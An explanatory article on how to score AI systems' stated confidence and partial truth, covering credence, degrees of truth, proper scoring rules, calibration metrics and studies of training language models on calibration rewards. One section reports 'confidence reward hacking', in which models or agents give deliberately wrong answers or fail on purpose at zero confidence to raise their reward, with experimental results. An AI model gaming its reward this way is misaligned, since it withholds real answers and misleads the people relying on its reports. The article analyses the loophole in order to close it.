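# Scoring AI systems that express graded confidence and partial truth

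## What it means for a claim to be uncertain or partly true

AI systems often answer a question with something short of a definite yes or no. A language model may give a probability, put "probably" in front of an assertion, decline to answer, or rate another person's claim "half true". Scoring such an answer means comparing it with the facts and rating it with a number. Meteorologists developed some of the earliest scoring methods to grade probability forecasts of the weather. Statisticians, logicians and philosophers of science have since worked on the same problem or related ones.

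Graded answers are hard to score partly because a value between 0 and 1 can measure several different things. If an AI system tells a doctor, "The drug halves hospital admissions and has no serious side effects," a reader might give that sentence 0.5, or another value below 1, for at least four good reasons. Each reason calls for a different check against the facts.

### Four reasons for a number between 0 and 1

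The system may lack the evidence to settle a claim, perhaps because the trials are still running or because its training data held only a press release. Its credence is then somewhere in the middle. Credence is how confident a person or system is in a claim, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Rebus Community's *Epistemology, Probability, and Science*, an open textbook chapter, gives the example of the claim that the number of people now living on Earth is odd rather than even. Most people would put their credence at 0.5, although the claim is either true or false, not half-true, because nobody can tell which it is.

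A rational believer's credences follow the rules of probability. Keefe (2016) points out in *Degrees of belief, expected and actual* that credence in two claims joined by "and" should be no greater than credence in either one. A system that is 0.7 sure of the fall in admissions and 0.6 sure that there are no serious side effects can be at most 0.6 sure of the full sentence. If the two claims are independent, the figure is 0.42, and it can be as low as 0.3 if one makes the other less likely.

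A claim can be hard to judge even when all the relevant facts are known. If every patient's record is open, and the worst event in any of them is a fainting spell that passed within the hour, a doctor may still hesitate to call it a serious side effect. No further record would end the hesitation, because it comes from the word "serious". Some logicians handle such cases with a degree of truth, which is how true a claim is, from 0 to 1, whatever anyone believes about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fuzzy Logic* introduces the scale with statements such as "Petr is young", where 0 means totally false and 1 means totally true. Keefe's example is Tek, a man of known height who is borderline tall. On a degree theory, "Tek is tall" might be true to degree 0.4, and "Tim is tall" to degree 0.45 if Tim is slightly taller.

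Philosophers disagree about whether degrees of truth exist. According to the epistemic theory of vagueness, a rival view that Keefe also discusses, the fainting spell either was or wasn't serious, and people just cannot find out which. Vagueness would then be a kind of ignorance, and credence would be enough to express it. A scorer can sometimes avoid the dispute by fixing a definition in advance. Drug regulators, for example, define "serious" to include events that kill, threaten life or put a patient in hospital. Under such a definition, the fainting spell is much less of a borderline case.

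The sentence may also be right in one half and wrong in the other. Suppose the drug does halve admissions but destroys the liver of one patient in a hundred. In classical logic the sentence is false, because "A and B" is true only when both A and B are true. But half of it is right, and the doctor would want to know which half. Plebani (2018), in *Partial Truth*, reports that many philosophers take a conjunction with a true part as the standard example of partial truth. He adopts the philosopher Stephen Yablo's definition, under which a claim is partly true if some non-trivial part of it is true. The natural name for the share of parts that are true is compound correctness, which is 0.5 here because one of the two parts is true.

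An analogy from the philosopher Paul Egré illustrates the difference between compound correctness and degree of truth. People describe a surface as "partly blue" when part of it is fully blue, and as "to some extent blue" when all of it is blue-green. The drug sentence with one false half is like the partly blue surface, while "No serious side effects", given the fainting spell on record, is like the blue-green one.

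Counting the true parts of a claim requires care about what counts as a part. Plebani describes a puzzle that he credits to the logician Kit Fine. Suppose "the drug cures blindness" is completely false and "aspirin is a medicine" is true. Then "the drug cures blindness or aspirin is a medicine" is also true. Joining that claim to "the drug cures blindness" with an "and" gives a claim with a true component. But this combined claim is logically equivalent to "the drug cures blindness", so a completely false claim comes out partly true. In one solution, which builds on Yablo's work, Plebani does not count the "or" claim as a genuine part, because the fact about aspirin that makes it true has no bearing on the original claim. In practice, someone has to list the parts before counting them.

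Finally, the figure may be inaccurate. If the real cut in admissions is 40 percent, "halves" is false but much closer to the truth than "doubles". Philosophers call this closeness truthlikeness or verisimilitude. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001) illustrates it with the eight planets of the solar system. "There are 9 planets" and "there are 9 billion planets" are both false, but the first is clearly closer to the truth.

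A claim's closeness to the truth is different from the degree of truth a theory of vagueness might give it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Why truthlikeness is not probability or vagueness* argues for this distinction with the case of Alan, who is exactly 179 cm tall. "Alan is exactly 178 cm tall" is clearly false on any good theory of vagueness, but very close to the truth. "Alan is tall" has a fairly high degree of truth, if there are such degrees, but is less close to the truth, so the two measures rank the claims in opposite orders. *Why I'm not a Bayesian*, a forum post, instead groups approximation with vagueness as motives for "fuzzy" truth values.

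That argument seems right for claims with precise content, but ordinary speech is looser. A doctor may read "halves" as "cuts by about half", and 40 percent is a borderline case of "about half", so on that reading the claim is true to some degree despite the error. The scorer therefore has to choose a reading before scoring the claim.

The term "partial truth" adds to the difficulty because the literature uses it in different senses. In the encyclopedia's entry on fuzzy logic, it means an intermediate degree of truth. Plebani and Yablo use it to mean having a true part. *A Theory of Partial Truth for Scientific Statements* (Romero 2026) uses it to mean how adequately a statement represents the facts, which for a single measured quantity comes down to closeness.

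### Strength of the evidence

People often confuse these four with a fifth quantity, the strength of the evidence. Medicine has a well-developed system for rating it, GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). Raters check the evidence for faults such as bias in the studies, disagreement between them and imprecise results, then assign it one of four levels of certainty, from high to very low. In *What is GRADE?*, the GRADE Working Group asks raters to rate each important outcome separately. The drug sentence would therefore get two ratings, which could easily differ, because a trial large enough to measure hospital admissions well may be far too small to detect rare cases of liver failure.

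GRADE also ties the ratings to wording, and a systematic review, *Effects of Remote Patient Monitoring on Health Care Utilization*, prints the grid of standard phrases. With high-certainty evidence a reviewer writes that a treatment "decreases" an outcome, with moderate certainty that it "probably decreases" it, and with low certainty that it "may decrease" it. Unlike most everyday hedges, this wording keeps certainty separate from the importance of the effect. In "probably decreases slightly", "probably" expresses the certainty and "slightly" expresses the importance.

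What GRADE calls "certainty" is different from credence, though the two are related because good evidence usually entitles people to be more confident of something. Two AI systems could both give 0.5 to the claim that the drug reduces admissions, one with no information about the drug and the other with the results of twenty trials that point in both directions about equally. A single new trial should change the first system's credence a lot and the second's hardly at all. Strong evidence can even require a middling credence. If excellent records show that half of all patients with some condition return to hospital within a year, then 0.5 is the right credence that the next such patient will.

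The economist John Maynard Keynes described this difference using the concept of "weight of argument", roughly the amount of relevant evidence regardless of which way it points. Peden (2018) uses that phrase because the more common "weight of evidence" can also mean how far the evidence confirms a hypothesis or, in law, the balance of evidence for guilt or innocence.

### Certain of a half-truth, half sure of a whole one

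Credence and the various kinds of partial truth vary independently. Suppose the final report of a trial establishes beyond doubt that a drug halves admissions and damages livers. A system with access to the report should have credence 0 in the sentence "the drug halves admissions and does not damage livers", but it can be certain, at credence 1, that exactly one half of the sentence is true. A day earlier, before the results were released, the same system might reasonably have had credence 0.5 in "the drug halves admissions", even though that claim was wholly true.

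A claim can also be highly probable without being close to the truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example that the number of planets is at least 0, which has the highest possible probability but gives almost no information. Similarly, an AI system could answer that the drug "may affect admissions in some patients", which nobody could show to be wrong but which doesn't help the doctor.

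Claims are harder to assess when they involve both ignorance and vagueness. Keefe discusses a man, Don, who is equally likely to have either of two heights, at which he would count as tall to degrees d₁ and d₂. The philosopher Nicholas J. J. Smith holds that one's degree of belief in a claim is its expected degree of truth, so one's degree of belief in "Don is tall" should be 0.5 × d₁ + 0.5 × d₂. If the first height had probability 0.8, it should be 0.8 × d₁ + 0.2 × d₂. Smith argues for this view partly on the grounds that acting requires a single degree of belief. For example, someone who wonders whether the dog Fido is dangerous, and hears it bark, cannot both back away slowly and run screaming.

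Keefe objects that Smith's formula uses an objective quantity where a subjective one belongs. Suppose Bob and Cam both know Tek's exact height, but Bob applies the word "tall" more generously. Their degrees of belief that Tek is tall differ, yet because neither is uncertain about the height, the formula assigns both of them the same degree of belief, equal to the claim's actual degree of truth. Keefe also doubts that people have a single, unified tendency to act from which one number could be read off. *Uncertainty, Vagueness, and Rational Decision*, a reply to Smith, argues against merging uncertainty and partial truth into one degree of belief, using an example in which two rational people with identical preferences and the same overall degree of belief make different decisions.

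Two doctors could each put 0.5 on the claim that a drug has "no serious side effects" for different reasons. One does so because the safety data arrive next week. The other has complete data showing fainting spells, which are a borderline case of a serious side effect. Only the first doctor has a reason to wait. Whatever the right theory of belief is, this is a strong practical argument for asking an AI system for two separate numbers, one for how likely a claim is to be true and one for how true it is.

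### What the system reports and what a scorer needs

An AI system's graded output takes five main forms, and the form alone does not always show which quantity the output represents.

- A number, as in "70 percent likely that the drug halves admissions". This is normally a credence, though a bare "confidence: 0.7" beside the whole drug sentence could also be a rating of the evidence.
- A hedge, meaning a word or phrase that weakens an assertion: "the drug probably halves admissions". In ordinary use "probably" expresses credence; in a GRADE review it marks the strength of the evidence.
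- An abstention: "I can't tell whether the drug has serious side effects."
- A range: "the drug cuts admissions by 35 to 55 percent".
- A verdict on a scale, such as "half true" or "mostly false", common when the system is checking a claim that somebody else has made. "Half true" might mean that one of two parts is right, that the figure is roughly right, or that a word in the claim is vague.

An abstention should not be converted into a number. Romero insists, about his own measure, that a statement has no value at all, rather than the value 0, when the evidence does not allow anyone to assess it. The same caution applies to credence. A scorer can grade an answer of "0.5" but not an abstention, even if the two systems are equally ignorant.

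To score any of these outputs, a scorer needs a definite claim, a report, a standard of truth and a formula. The claim that a drug "halves admissions" leaves open which patients, over what period, compared with what treatment, and how much rounding is fair. If it means a cut of exactly 50 percent, it is almost certainly false for any drug. The report is what the system said about the claim, and the scorer must first establish whether it is a credence, a degree of truth or something else.

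The standard of truth may be a plain true or false, a degree of truth, a list of the claim's parts with each one marked, or a measured figure such as 40 percent. The standard can itself be wrong. Romero imagines a quantity whose real value is 100 units and an instrument with an undetected fault that reads 110. Judged by the instrument, a claim of 110 is perfect and a claim of 100 is inaccurate. Recalibrating the instrument reverses the ranking. A benchmark with errors in its answer key misjudges an AI system in the same way.

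The formula turns the report and the truth into a score. *Epistemic Vindication, Truthlikeness and Credence* (Mărginean, 2026) describes two main approaches to judging a person's accuracy, one that orders propositions by their closeness to the truth and one that grades probability assignments. A formula from one approach can go badly wrong on a report that belongs to the other. Suppose a system correctly rates the drug sentence "half true", because admissions fell by half but livers failed. If a scorer converts that verdict into a credence of 0.5 and marks the sentence as false, the system gets the same score as one that had no idea and guessed 0.5.

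## Scoring rules that reward honest confidence

Developers train AI systems to get good scores, so the formula that grades a system's confidence also affects the confidence it states. Suppose a system has a credence of 0.7 that a drug reduces hospital admissions. If it could expect a better score by stating 0.9, training on that score would teach it to exaggerate. Statisticians prevent this with proper scoring rules. A scoring rule is a formula that grades a stated credence once the truth is known. It is proper if no report has a better expected score than one's real credence, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score. The stricter condition matters because a rule that gave all reports the same score would be proper but would give the system no reason to be honest.

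The expected score is the average of the scores the system would get if the claim were true and if it were false, weighted by the system's credence in each outcome.

### The Brier, log and spherical scores

The best-known strictly proper rule is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier published in 1950 in a journal of meteorology as a way to check probability forecasts. It is the squared difference between the stated credence and the truth. Write q for the stated credence, and let y be 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. The score is (q − y)², and lower is better. A system whose real credence is p therefore expects a score of

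p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q².

Multiplying this out gives p − 2pq + q², which is the same as

(q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The report q appears only in the first term, which is never negative and is zero only when q equals p. The honest report therefore has a lower expected score than any other report, so the Brier score is strictly proper.

If a system has a credence of 0.7 that the drug works and reports it honestly, its expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If it reports 1 instead, it scores 0 when the drug works and 1 when it doesn't, for an expected score of 0.30. Exaggerating worsens the expected score by 0.09, the square of the 0.3 by which the system overstated its credence. A smaller exaggeration, such as reporting 0.75, adds only 0.0025. The remaining 0.21 comes from the system's uncertainty about the drug, and no report can remove it.

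The squaring matters because the plain distance between q and y, called the absolute error, is an improper score. At a real credence of 0.7, the honest report has an expected error of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, while a report of 1 has an expected error of only 0.30. In general, the expected error is p + (1 − 2p)q, which is linear in q, so the best report is always 0 or 1 unless p is exactly 0.5. A system trained on absolute error would learn to round every credence to 0 or 1, and its stated confidence would carry no more information than a plain yes or no.

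The log score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the system gave to the actual outcome. If the system gives a claim probability q, the score is −ln q when the claim is true and −ln(1 − q) when it is false. If the claim has probability p of being true, the derivative of the expected score with respect to q is (q − p)/(q(1 − q)). This is negative when q is below p and positive when q is above it, so the expected score is lowest at q = p.

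The spherical score is the same probability divided by √(q² + (1 − q)²), with a minus sign in front so that lower is better. If one arrow runs from the origin to (p, 1 − p) and another from the origin to (q, 1 − q), the expected score is minus the length of the first arrow's projection onto the direction of the second. The projection is longest, and the expected score lowest, when the arrows point the same way, which happens only when q equals p.

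The best report is therefore the same under all three rules, but the rules differ in how heavily they penalise confident mistakes. The table gives the scores for a false claim at various stated credences. It adds 1 to the spherical score so that a perfect report gets 0, which doesn't change the incentives.

| Stated credence in a false claim | Brier | Log | Spherical, plus 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.29 |
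| 0.7 | 0.49 | 1.20 | 0.61 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 2.30 | 0.89 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 4.61 | 0.99 |
| 0.999 | 0.998 | 6.91 | 0.999 |
| 1 | 1 | infinite | 1 |

Under the Brier and spherical rules, raising stated confidence above 0.99 barely increases the penalty for a wrong answer. Under the log rule, each additional nine adds 2.3 to that penalty. If two systems each get 99 out of 100 answers right, and one always states 0.99 while the other always states 0.9999, their average Brier scores differ by about 1 percent. Their average log scores are 0.056 and 0.092, so the overconfident system does about 65 percent worse.

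The log score seems the better choice when it matters whether a risk is one in a hundred or one in ten thousand. But a single false claim stated at credence 1 makes the average infinite, however good the other answers were, and an error in the answer key could do the same to a system that was right. Users of the log score usually clip extreme credences, moving them slightly inward. For example, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, treat anything above 0.999 as 0.999 and anything below 0.001 as 0.001, which caps the log score at about 6.9.

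The three rules differ in how quickly the expected score worsens as the report q moves away from the real credence p. For each rule, the rate is (q − p) multiplied by a positive weight that can depend on q. The Brier score's weight is 2 everywhere. The log score's weight is 4 at a report of 0.5 and about 101 at 0.99. The spherical score's weight falls from 2.8 at 0.5 to about 1 near the ends. Any other positive weight also gives a strictly proper rule, so a developer can choose where on the scale errors matter most.

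### When the system also chooses the answer

Unlike a weather forecaster, a language model that answers an open question can choose what it is graded on, because it writes the answer and then states its confidence that the answer is right. Suppose someone asks in what year a drug was first sold, and the model's best answer is 2011, with a credence of 0.7. If it states that answer with confidence 0.7, its expected Brier score is 0.21. But it could also answer "1066" with confidence 0 and get a perfect Brier score of 0. That report would also be honest, since the model's credence in 1066 is 0.

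Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, fix this by adding a point for a right answer. Here y is 1 if the answer is right, q is the stated confidence, and the reward, for which higher is better, is

y − (q − y)².

If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected value of y is p and the expected Brier score is (q − p)² + p(1 − p). Subtracting the second from the first leaves

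p² − (q − p)².

For any given answer, the best confidence is still q = p, which gives an expected reward of p². This rises with p, so the best answer is the one most likely to be right. In the example, "2011" at 0.7 has an expected reward of 0.49, compared with 0.04 for a second guess with a 0.2 chance of being right and zero for "1066".

The same repair does not work for the log score. With one point added for a right answer, an honest model whose best answer has probability p of being right expects a score of p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p). This is 0.09 at p = 0.7, −0.07 at p = 0.6 and −0.19 at p = 0.5. The model can get 0 by giving a surely wrong answer at confidence 0, so when p is below about 0.648, a deliberately wrong answer scores higher than its best answer would on average.

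A larger bonus would lower the break-even point but never eliminate it, because of right answers given with low confidence. At a confidence of 0.01, the log penalty is 4.6 points greater if the answer is right than if it is wrong. This gap grows without limit as the confidence approaches 0, so no fixed bonus can offset it. For the Brier score, the gap is 1 − 2q, which never exceeds 1, so a bonus of one point is just enough. A one-point bonus is also just enough for the spherical score.

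Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, work out in general which rewards avoid the loophole, which they call "confidence reward hacking". They allow the rewards for right and wrong answers to be any smooth functions of the stated confidence. To close the loophole, a proper reward only needs to give a right answer at least as much as a wrong one at the lowest possible confidence.

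This is because an honest model's expected reward changes with p at a rate equal to the reward for a right answer minus the reward for a wrong one, both at confidence p. As confidence rises, the reward for a right answer never falls and the reward for a wrong one never rises, so the difference is smallest at the lowest confidence. If the difference is at least zero there, it is at least zero at every confidence level, and an honest model's expected reward never falls when its answer becomes more likely to be right.

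Damani and colleagues' reward only just passes this test, because right and wrong answers both earn 0 at confidence 0. Doubling the weight on the Brier term makes it fail. A right answer at confidence 0 then earns −1, and a deliberately wrong answer becomes the better choice whenever the best answer has a probability below 0.5.

A safe reward can therefore still penalise confident mistakes without limit. One of Tan and colleagues' rewards gives q for a right answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. The second value falls towards minus infinity as q approaches 1, as with the log score, but both values are 0 at confidence 0 and the reward is strictly proper. So a developer can penalise overconfidence as severely as the log score does, as long as the reward does not penalise right answers given with low confidence as severely too. Tan and colleagues also derive the same family of safe rewards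 from exams that allow a system to decline to answer.

The loophole also appears in practice. Tan and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen 2.5 with 3 billion parameters, on four sets of questions. When they rewarded it with the Brier or log score alone, its accuracy fell to 0.03 percent or less on every set. With a one-point bonus added to the log score, the results varied. On HotpotQA-Modified, a set of questions from which the researchers had removed some of the source documents, the unsafe rewards cost the model a larger share of its right answers on harder questions:

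| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 63% | 43% | 21% |
| Bonus and Brier score | 63% | 42% | 20% |
| Bonus and double Brier score | 53% | 23% | 10% |
| Bonus and log score | 20% | 6% | 2% |

This is roughly the pattern the theory predicts, since giving up increases the model's reward only when its chance of being right is low. The model sometimes answered "Unknown" with confidence 0. On DeepMath-103K, a set of difficult mathematics problems, both of the unsafe rewards in the table reduced accuracy to almost nothing. They did little harm on the original HotpotQA questions, however, and Tan and colleagues note that Damani and colleagues had also tried unsafe rewards without demonstrating any hacking. An unsafe reward makes hacking possible, but training may not lead to it. Hacking is hard to detect because overall accuracy can rise while the model gives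 up on some questions.

A safe reward doesn't guarantee a good result either, because the theory describes the best possible policy and a training run can stop well short of it. The reward with unlimited penalties for confident mistakes satisfies Tan and colleagues' conditions, yet the model trained on it solved only 33 percent of the easy DeepMath problems, against 53 percent for the model rewarded only for right answers.

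Clipping confidence is another way to close the loophole. Keeping it between 1/203 and 202/203 limits the log penalty, so a large enough bonus can outweigh it. Tan and colleagues gave the log term a weight of about 0.19, which makes the reward safe over that range, and found no sign of hacking.

### Training language models on scoring rules

Developers often train reasoning models by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training makes the more highly rewarded attempts more likely. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A wild guess then has a higher expected reward than admitting ignorance, and the model's stated confidence does not affect the reward.

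Damani and colleagues call their alternative reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. To create uncertainty, they removed one paragraph from a third of the questions and both from another third. The model had to reason, answer, analyse what might be wrong with its answer, and then state a confidence between 0 and 1.

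One measure of the results was expected calibration error, which sorts answers into bands by stated confidence, finds the gap in each band between the average confidence and the share of right answers, and averages the gaps. Zero is perfect. On HotpotQA, the error was 0.37 for a model trained only to answer correctly and 0.03 for the RLCR model. Their accuracy was nearly the same, at 63.0 percent and 62.1 percent respectively.

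The model trained only on right answers also had a Brier score of 0.37, and 37 percent of its answers were wrong, as one would expect if it claimed near certainty every time. The RLCR model's Brier score was 0.21, but a model with the same accuracy could have scored about 0.24 by attaching a confidence of 0.62 to every answer. Most of the improvement therefore came from no longer claiming certainty, and a smaller part came from telling good answers from bad ones.

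Damani and colleagues also got most of this gain without RLCR, by leaving the first model unchanged and training a second model to estimate the chance that each answer was right. This gave a calibration error of 0.07 and a Brier score of 0.22. RLCR's practical advantage is that it needs only one model. It also did better on six other sets of questions, with an average Brier score of 0.21 against 0.27 for the better of two such second models. Its calibration error on those sets was still 0.21, so a user who relied on its stated confidence in a subject unfamiliar to the model would often be misled.

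The written analysis of possible mistakes contributed less than the reward. Without the analysis, the RLCR model's calibration error on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09. Adding a similar analysis to the model rewarded only for right answers reduced its error from 0.37 to 0.34.

Another way to avoid the loophole is to stop the model from changing its answer. In *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025), the model answers first, and training then adjusts only its confidence, a whole number from 0 to 10. Damani and colleagues warn that rewarding calibration alone can lead a model to give deliberately wrong answers, and Tan and colleagues' results support this. Because the answer is fixed here, the warning does not apply, and a clipped log score with no bonus is safe to use.

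Bani-Harouni and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. Its calibration error fell from 0.346 to 0.023 while its accuracy stayed at 63 percent. The chance that a right answer had a higher confidence than a wrong one rose from 0.59 to 0.86, where 0.5 would be guesswork. On medical exam questions the calibration error fell from 0.448 to 0.115, but on a set of common-sense questions it rose slightly, from 0.282 to 0.293. Unlike RLCR, their method does not also train the model to give better answers.

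*ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trains a language model with the Brier score but without reinforcement learning. Just before the model writes a confidence such as "80", it has a probability for each number it might write. ConfTuner calculates the Brier score that each number from 0 to 100 percent would receive, averages these scores weighted by the model's probabilities, and adjusts the model to reduce that average.

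Li and colleagues prove that the average score is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the number closest to its real chance of being right. Spreading the probability over other numbers raises the average. A model that is equally likely to write "0" and "100" has an average score of 0.5, while one that always writes "50" has a score of 0.25, although the mean stated confidence is the same. The score therefore rewards a model for consistently stating the number closest to its real chance of being right, which matters to a user who sees only one answer.

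An 8-billion-parameter Llama model's average calibration error across five sets of questions fell from 0.277 to 0.108 after training on HotpotQA. A Qwen model's error fell less, from 0.378 to 0.287. How well the method works evidently depends on the model as well as the scoring rule.

Some questions call for several answers, such as a list of possible diagnoses. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani et al., 2026) extends RLCR to these questions by giving a point for each right answer and subtracting the average Brier score over the list. On a set of medical cases, the calibration error for the first diagnosis on the list was only 0.01. On HotpotQA questions with missing paragraphs, the error for the first answer was 0.31, much worse than the 0.13 for a model trained with RLCR to give one answer.

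Puri and colleagues attribute the problem to the model's tendency to give confidences that add up to 1. That would be right if one of the three answers had to be correct, but on these questions all three were wrong more than 70 percent of the time. Lower confidences would have earned a higher reward, but the model did not learn to give them in training.

Developers can also apply scoring rules to each step of an agent's run. An AI agent repairing a program, for instance, could state after every step how likely it is to succeed in the end, and a proper scoring rule could grade all of those statements once the run has succeeded or failed. But because the agent influences the outcome, it could get a perfect score under the Brier score alone by stating a probability of 0 throughout and failing on purpose.

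A bonus for success prevents deliberate failure only if it is large enough for the number of steps. Suppose the bonus is one point, the run has ten steps, and the agent's credence in success stays at p throughout. If the reward subtracts the sum of the ten Brier scores, an honest agent expects a reward of p − 10p(1 − p), which is negative unless p is above 0.9. An agent with less than a 90 percent chance of success would then do better by failing deliberately. Subtracting the average of the ten scores instead restores the original expected reward of p².

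Forecasting also avoids the loophole, because the question fixes the event and the model cannot affect it. This makes it a good setting for comparing scoring rules. Turtel and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, on 7,076 questions about news events, such as whether a candidate would win an election. They gave the model only news from before a cutoff date and changed only the scoring rule between runs. They tested each version on 965 other questions. The event happened in 28.5 percent of these, so a forecaster who stated 0.285 every time would have had a Brier score of about 0.204.

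| Rule used in training | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.186 | 0.110 |
| Log | 0.165 | 0.043 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 |
| Beta(2,8), most weight on low probabilities | 0.168 | 0.045 |
| Beta(8,8), most weight near 0.5 | 0.173 | 0.095 |

All five rules improved the forecasts, and the first four gave similar Brier scores. The model trained on the Brier score was ahead by 0.0005 in the main comparison, which used one training run for each rule. When Turtel and colleagues repeated the log and Brier conditions with three runs each, the order reversed. The log-trained models had an average Brier score of 0.1651, and the Brier-trained models had 0.1662. These differences are too small to justify choosing one rule over the other. The log-trained models had a lower average calibration error over the three runs, 0.043 compared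 with 0.066, but one of the three was about as poorly calibrated as the Brier-trained models.

The weakest result was for Beta(8,8), a strictly proper rule whose weight at a forecast of 0.1 is less than a thousandth of its weight at 0.5. Most of the events in the test did not happen, so many good forecasts should be low, and the rule provides almost no training signal in that range. This probably explains the poor calibration, although a single run can't establish it. The experiment used one model and one set of questions, and three of its five authors work for Lightning Rod Labs, the company whose software built the question set.

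## Calibration and what it leaves out

In Turtel and colleagues' repeated forecasting runs, the log-trained and Brier-trained models had almost the same average Brier score but clearly different calibration errors. This can happen because calibration is only one of several qualities that a Brier score combines.

Calibration is agreement between the credences a system states and how often its claims are true. If a system is perfectly calibrated, 70 percent of the claims it holds at 0.7 are true, as are 20 percent of those at 0.2, and so on. Calibration is a property of a set of reports. If a system gives a drug a 0.7 chance of working and the drug fails, that one case is almost no evidence of how well calibrated the system is.

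### Measuring calibration

A reliability diagram graphs calibration, with stated credence on the horizontal axis and the share of claims that turned out true on the vertical axis. The scorer sorts the claims into bands by stated credence, often ten bands of equal width, and plots one point for each band. Perfect calibration puts every point on the diagonal. A point below the diagonal means the credences in that band were too high.

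Expected calibration error (ECE), which appeared in the previous section, is the average vertical distance between the points and the diagonal, with each band weighted by the number of claims in it. If band k contains n_k of the N claims, their average stated credence is q_k, and a share o_k of them is true, then

ECE = Σ (n_k / N) × |q_k − o_k|.

*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) compares a language model's stated probabilities of solving open conjectures in geometric analysis with its actual results, in a table small enough to work through by hand. The main analysis covers 87 conjectures, of which the model solved 9.

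| Stated probability | Conjectures | Average stated | Share solved | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 0.525 | 0.048 | 0.477 |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 0.621 | 0.053 | 0.568 |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 0.724 | 0.176 | 0.548 |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 0.825 | 0.375 | 0.450 |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0.900 | 0 | 0.900 |

Multiplying each gap by the number of conjectures in its band, adding the results and dividing by 87 gives an ECE of 0.513. The model was badly overconfident in every band. Its probabilities still had some value, because the share of conjectures solved rises from 5 percent in the lowest band to 38 percent in the fourth, a rise that ECE does not measure.

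### Murphy's decomposition

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy published a way to split the Brier score into parts that separate these two things. Take all the claims that receive the same credence q_k, and let o_k be the share of them that is true. Their average Brier score is

(q_k − o_k)² + o_k(1 − o_k).

This is the formula for the expected Brier score from the previous section, with an observed share in place of a probability. The average of the first term over all claims is the miscalibration. The second term is large when a group mixes true and false claims evenly. If ō is the share of all claims that are true, called the base rate, the average of the second term equals ō(1 − ō) minus the average of (o_k − ō)². Therefore

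Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + base-rate uncertainty,

where resolution is the average of (o_k − ō)² and base-rate uncertainty is ō(1 − ō). Resolution is how far a system's credences separate claims that turn out true from those that turn out false. It is zero if every group has the same share of true claims, and it reaches its maximum, the base-rate uncertainty, if every group is entirely true or entirely false.

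Suppose half the claims in a long list are true. One system gives every claim a confidence of 0.5. A second gives 0.9 to half the claims and 0.1 to the rest, but 80% of the first group and 20% of the second are true. A third divides the claims the same way but gives the two groups 0.8 and 0.2.

| Credences stated | Miscalibration | Resolution | Base-rate uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
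| 0.5 throughout | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.16 |

The system that always states 0.5 has the worst score even though it is perfectly calibrated. The overconfident system is miscalibrated but far more useful, because it generally gives true claims higher confidence than false ones.

A lower Brier score does not always mean better calibration, although people often say it does. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) says so when it defines the score, but its own results contradict the claim. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a better Brier score than Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.149 against 0.183, but a worse ECE, 0.141 against 0.110. A lower Brier score reliably indicates better calibration only when resolution and the base rate stay fixed, as when a developer adjusts one system's stated numbers without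 changing how it sorts the claims.

For the conjectures, Murphy's terms are 0.267 for miscalibration, 0.010 for resolution and 0.093 for base-rate uncertainty, which combine to 0.350. The reported Brier score is slightly higher, at 0.351, because the probabilities within a band were not all identical. Always stating 0.5 would have scored 0.25, and always stating the true success rate of 0.103 would have scored 0.093.

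Nearly all of the model's excess error was therefore miscalibration, which is the easier fault to fix. With enough past results, a developer can replace each stated probability with the success rate observed at that level. On these 87 conjectures, that would have lowered the score to about 0.083, although success rates based on nine solved problems are too uncertain to rely on. Recalibration cannot increase resolution, which requires the system to distinguish true claims from false ones better.

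### Weaknesses of expected calibration error

ECE depends on where the scorer draws the bands. Suppose a system states a credence of 0.62 for a hundred claims, of which 50 are true, and 0.68 for another hundred, of which 80 are true. In a single band from 0.6 to 0.7, the average credence is 0.65 and 65 percent of the claims are true, so the ECE is 0. If the bands are half as wide, the two groups are scored separately and the ECE is 0.12.

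Some calibration errors cancel out no matter how narrow the confidence bands are. A system might state 0.7 for every answer and be right 90 percent of the time about history but 50 percent of the time about medicine. If the test has equal numbers of questions on each subject, the ECE is 0, but a doctor who relied on the 0.7 would trust the medical answers too much. The scorer can find this error only by checking each subject separately.

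Narrow bands also contain fewer claims, so chance alone produces larger gaps. If a perfectly calibrated system states 0.7 for ten claims, the share that turns out true differs from 0.7 by an average of 0.11. For a thousand claims, the average is about 0.01. Because ECE uses absolute values, chance gaps above and below the diagonal add up instead of canceling out, and a small test makes a well-calibrated system look miscalibrated.

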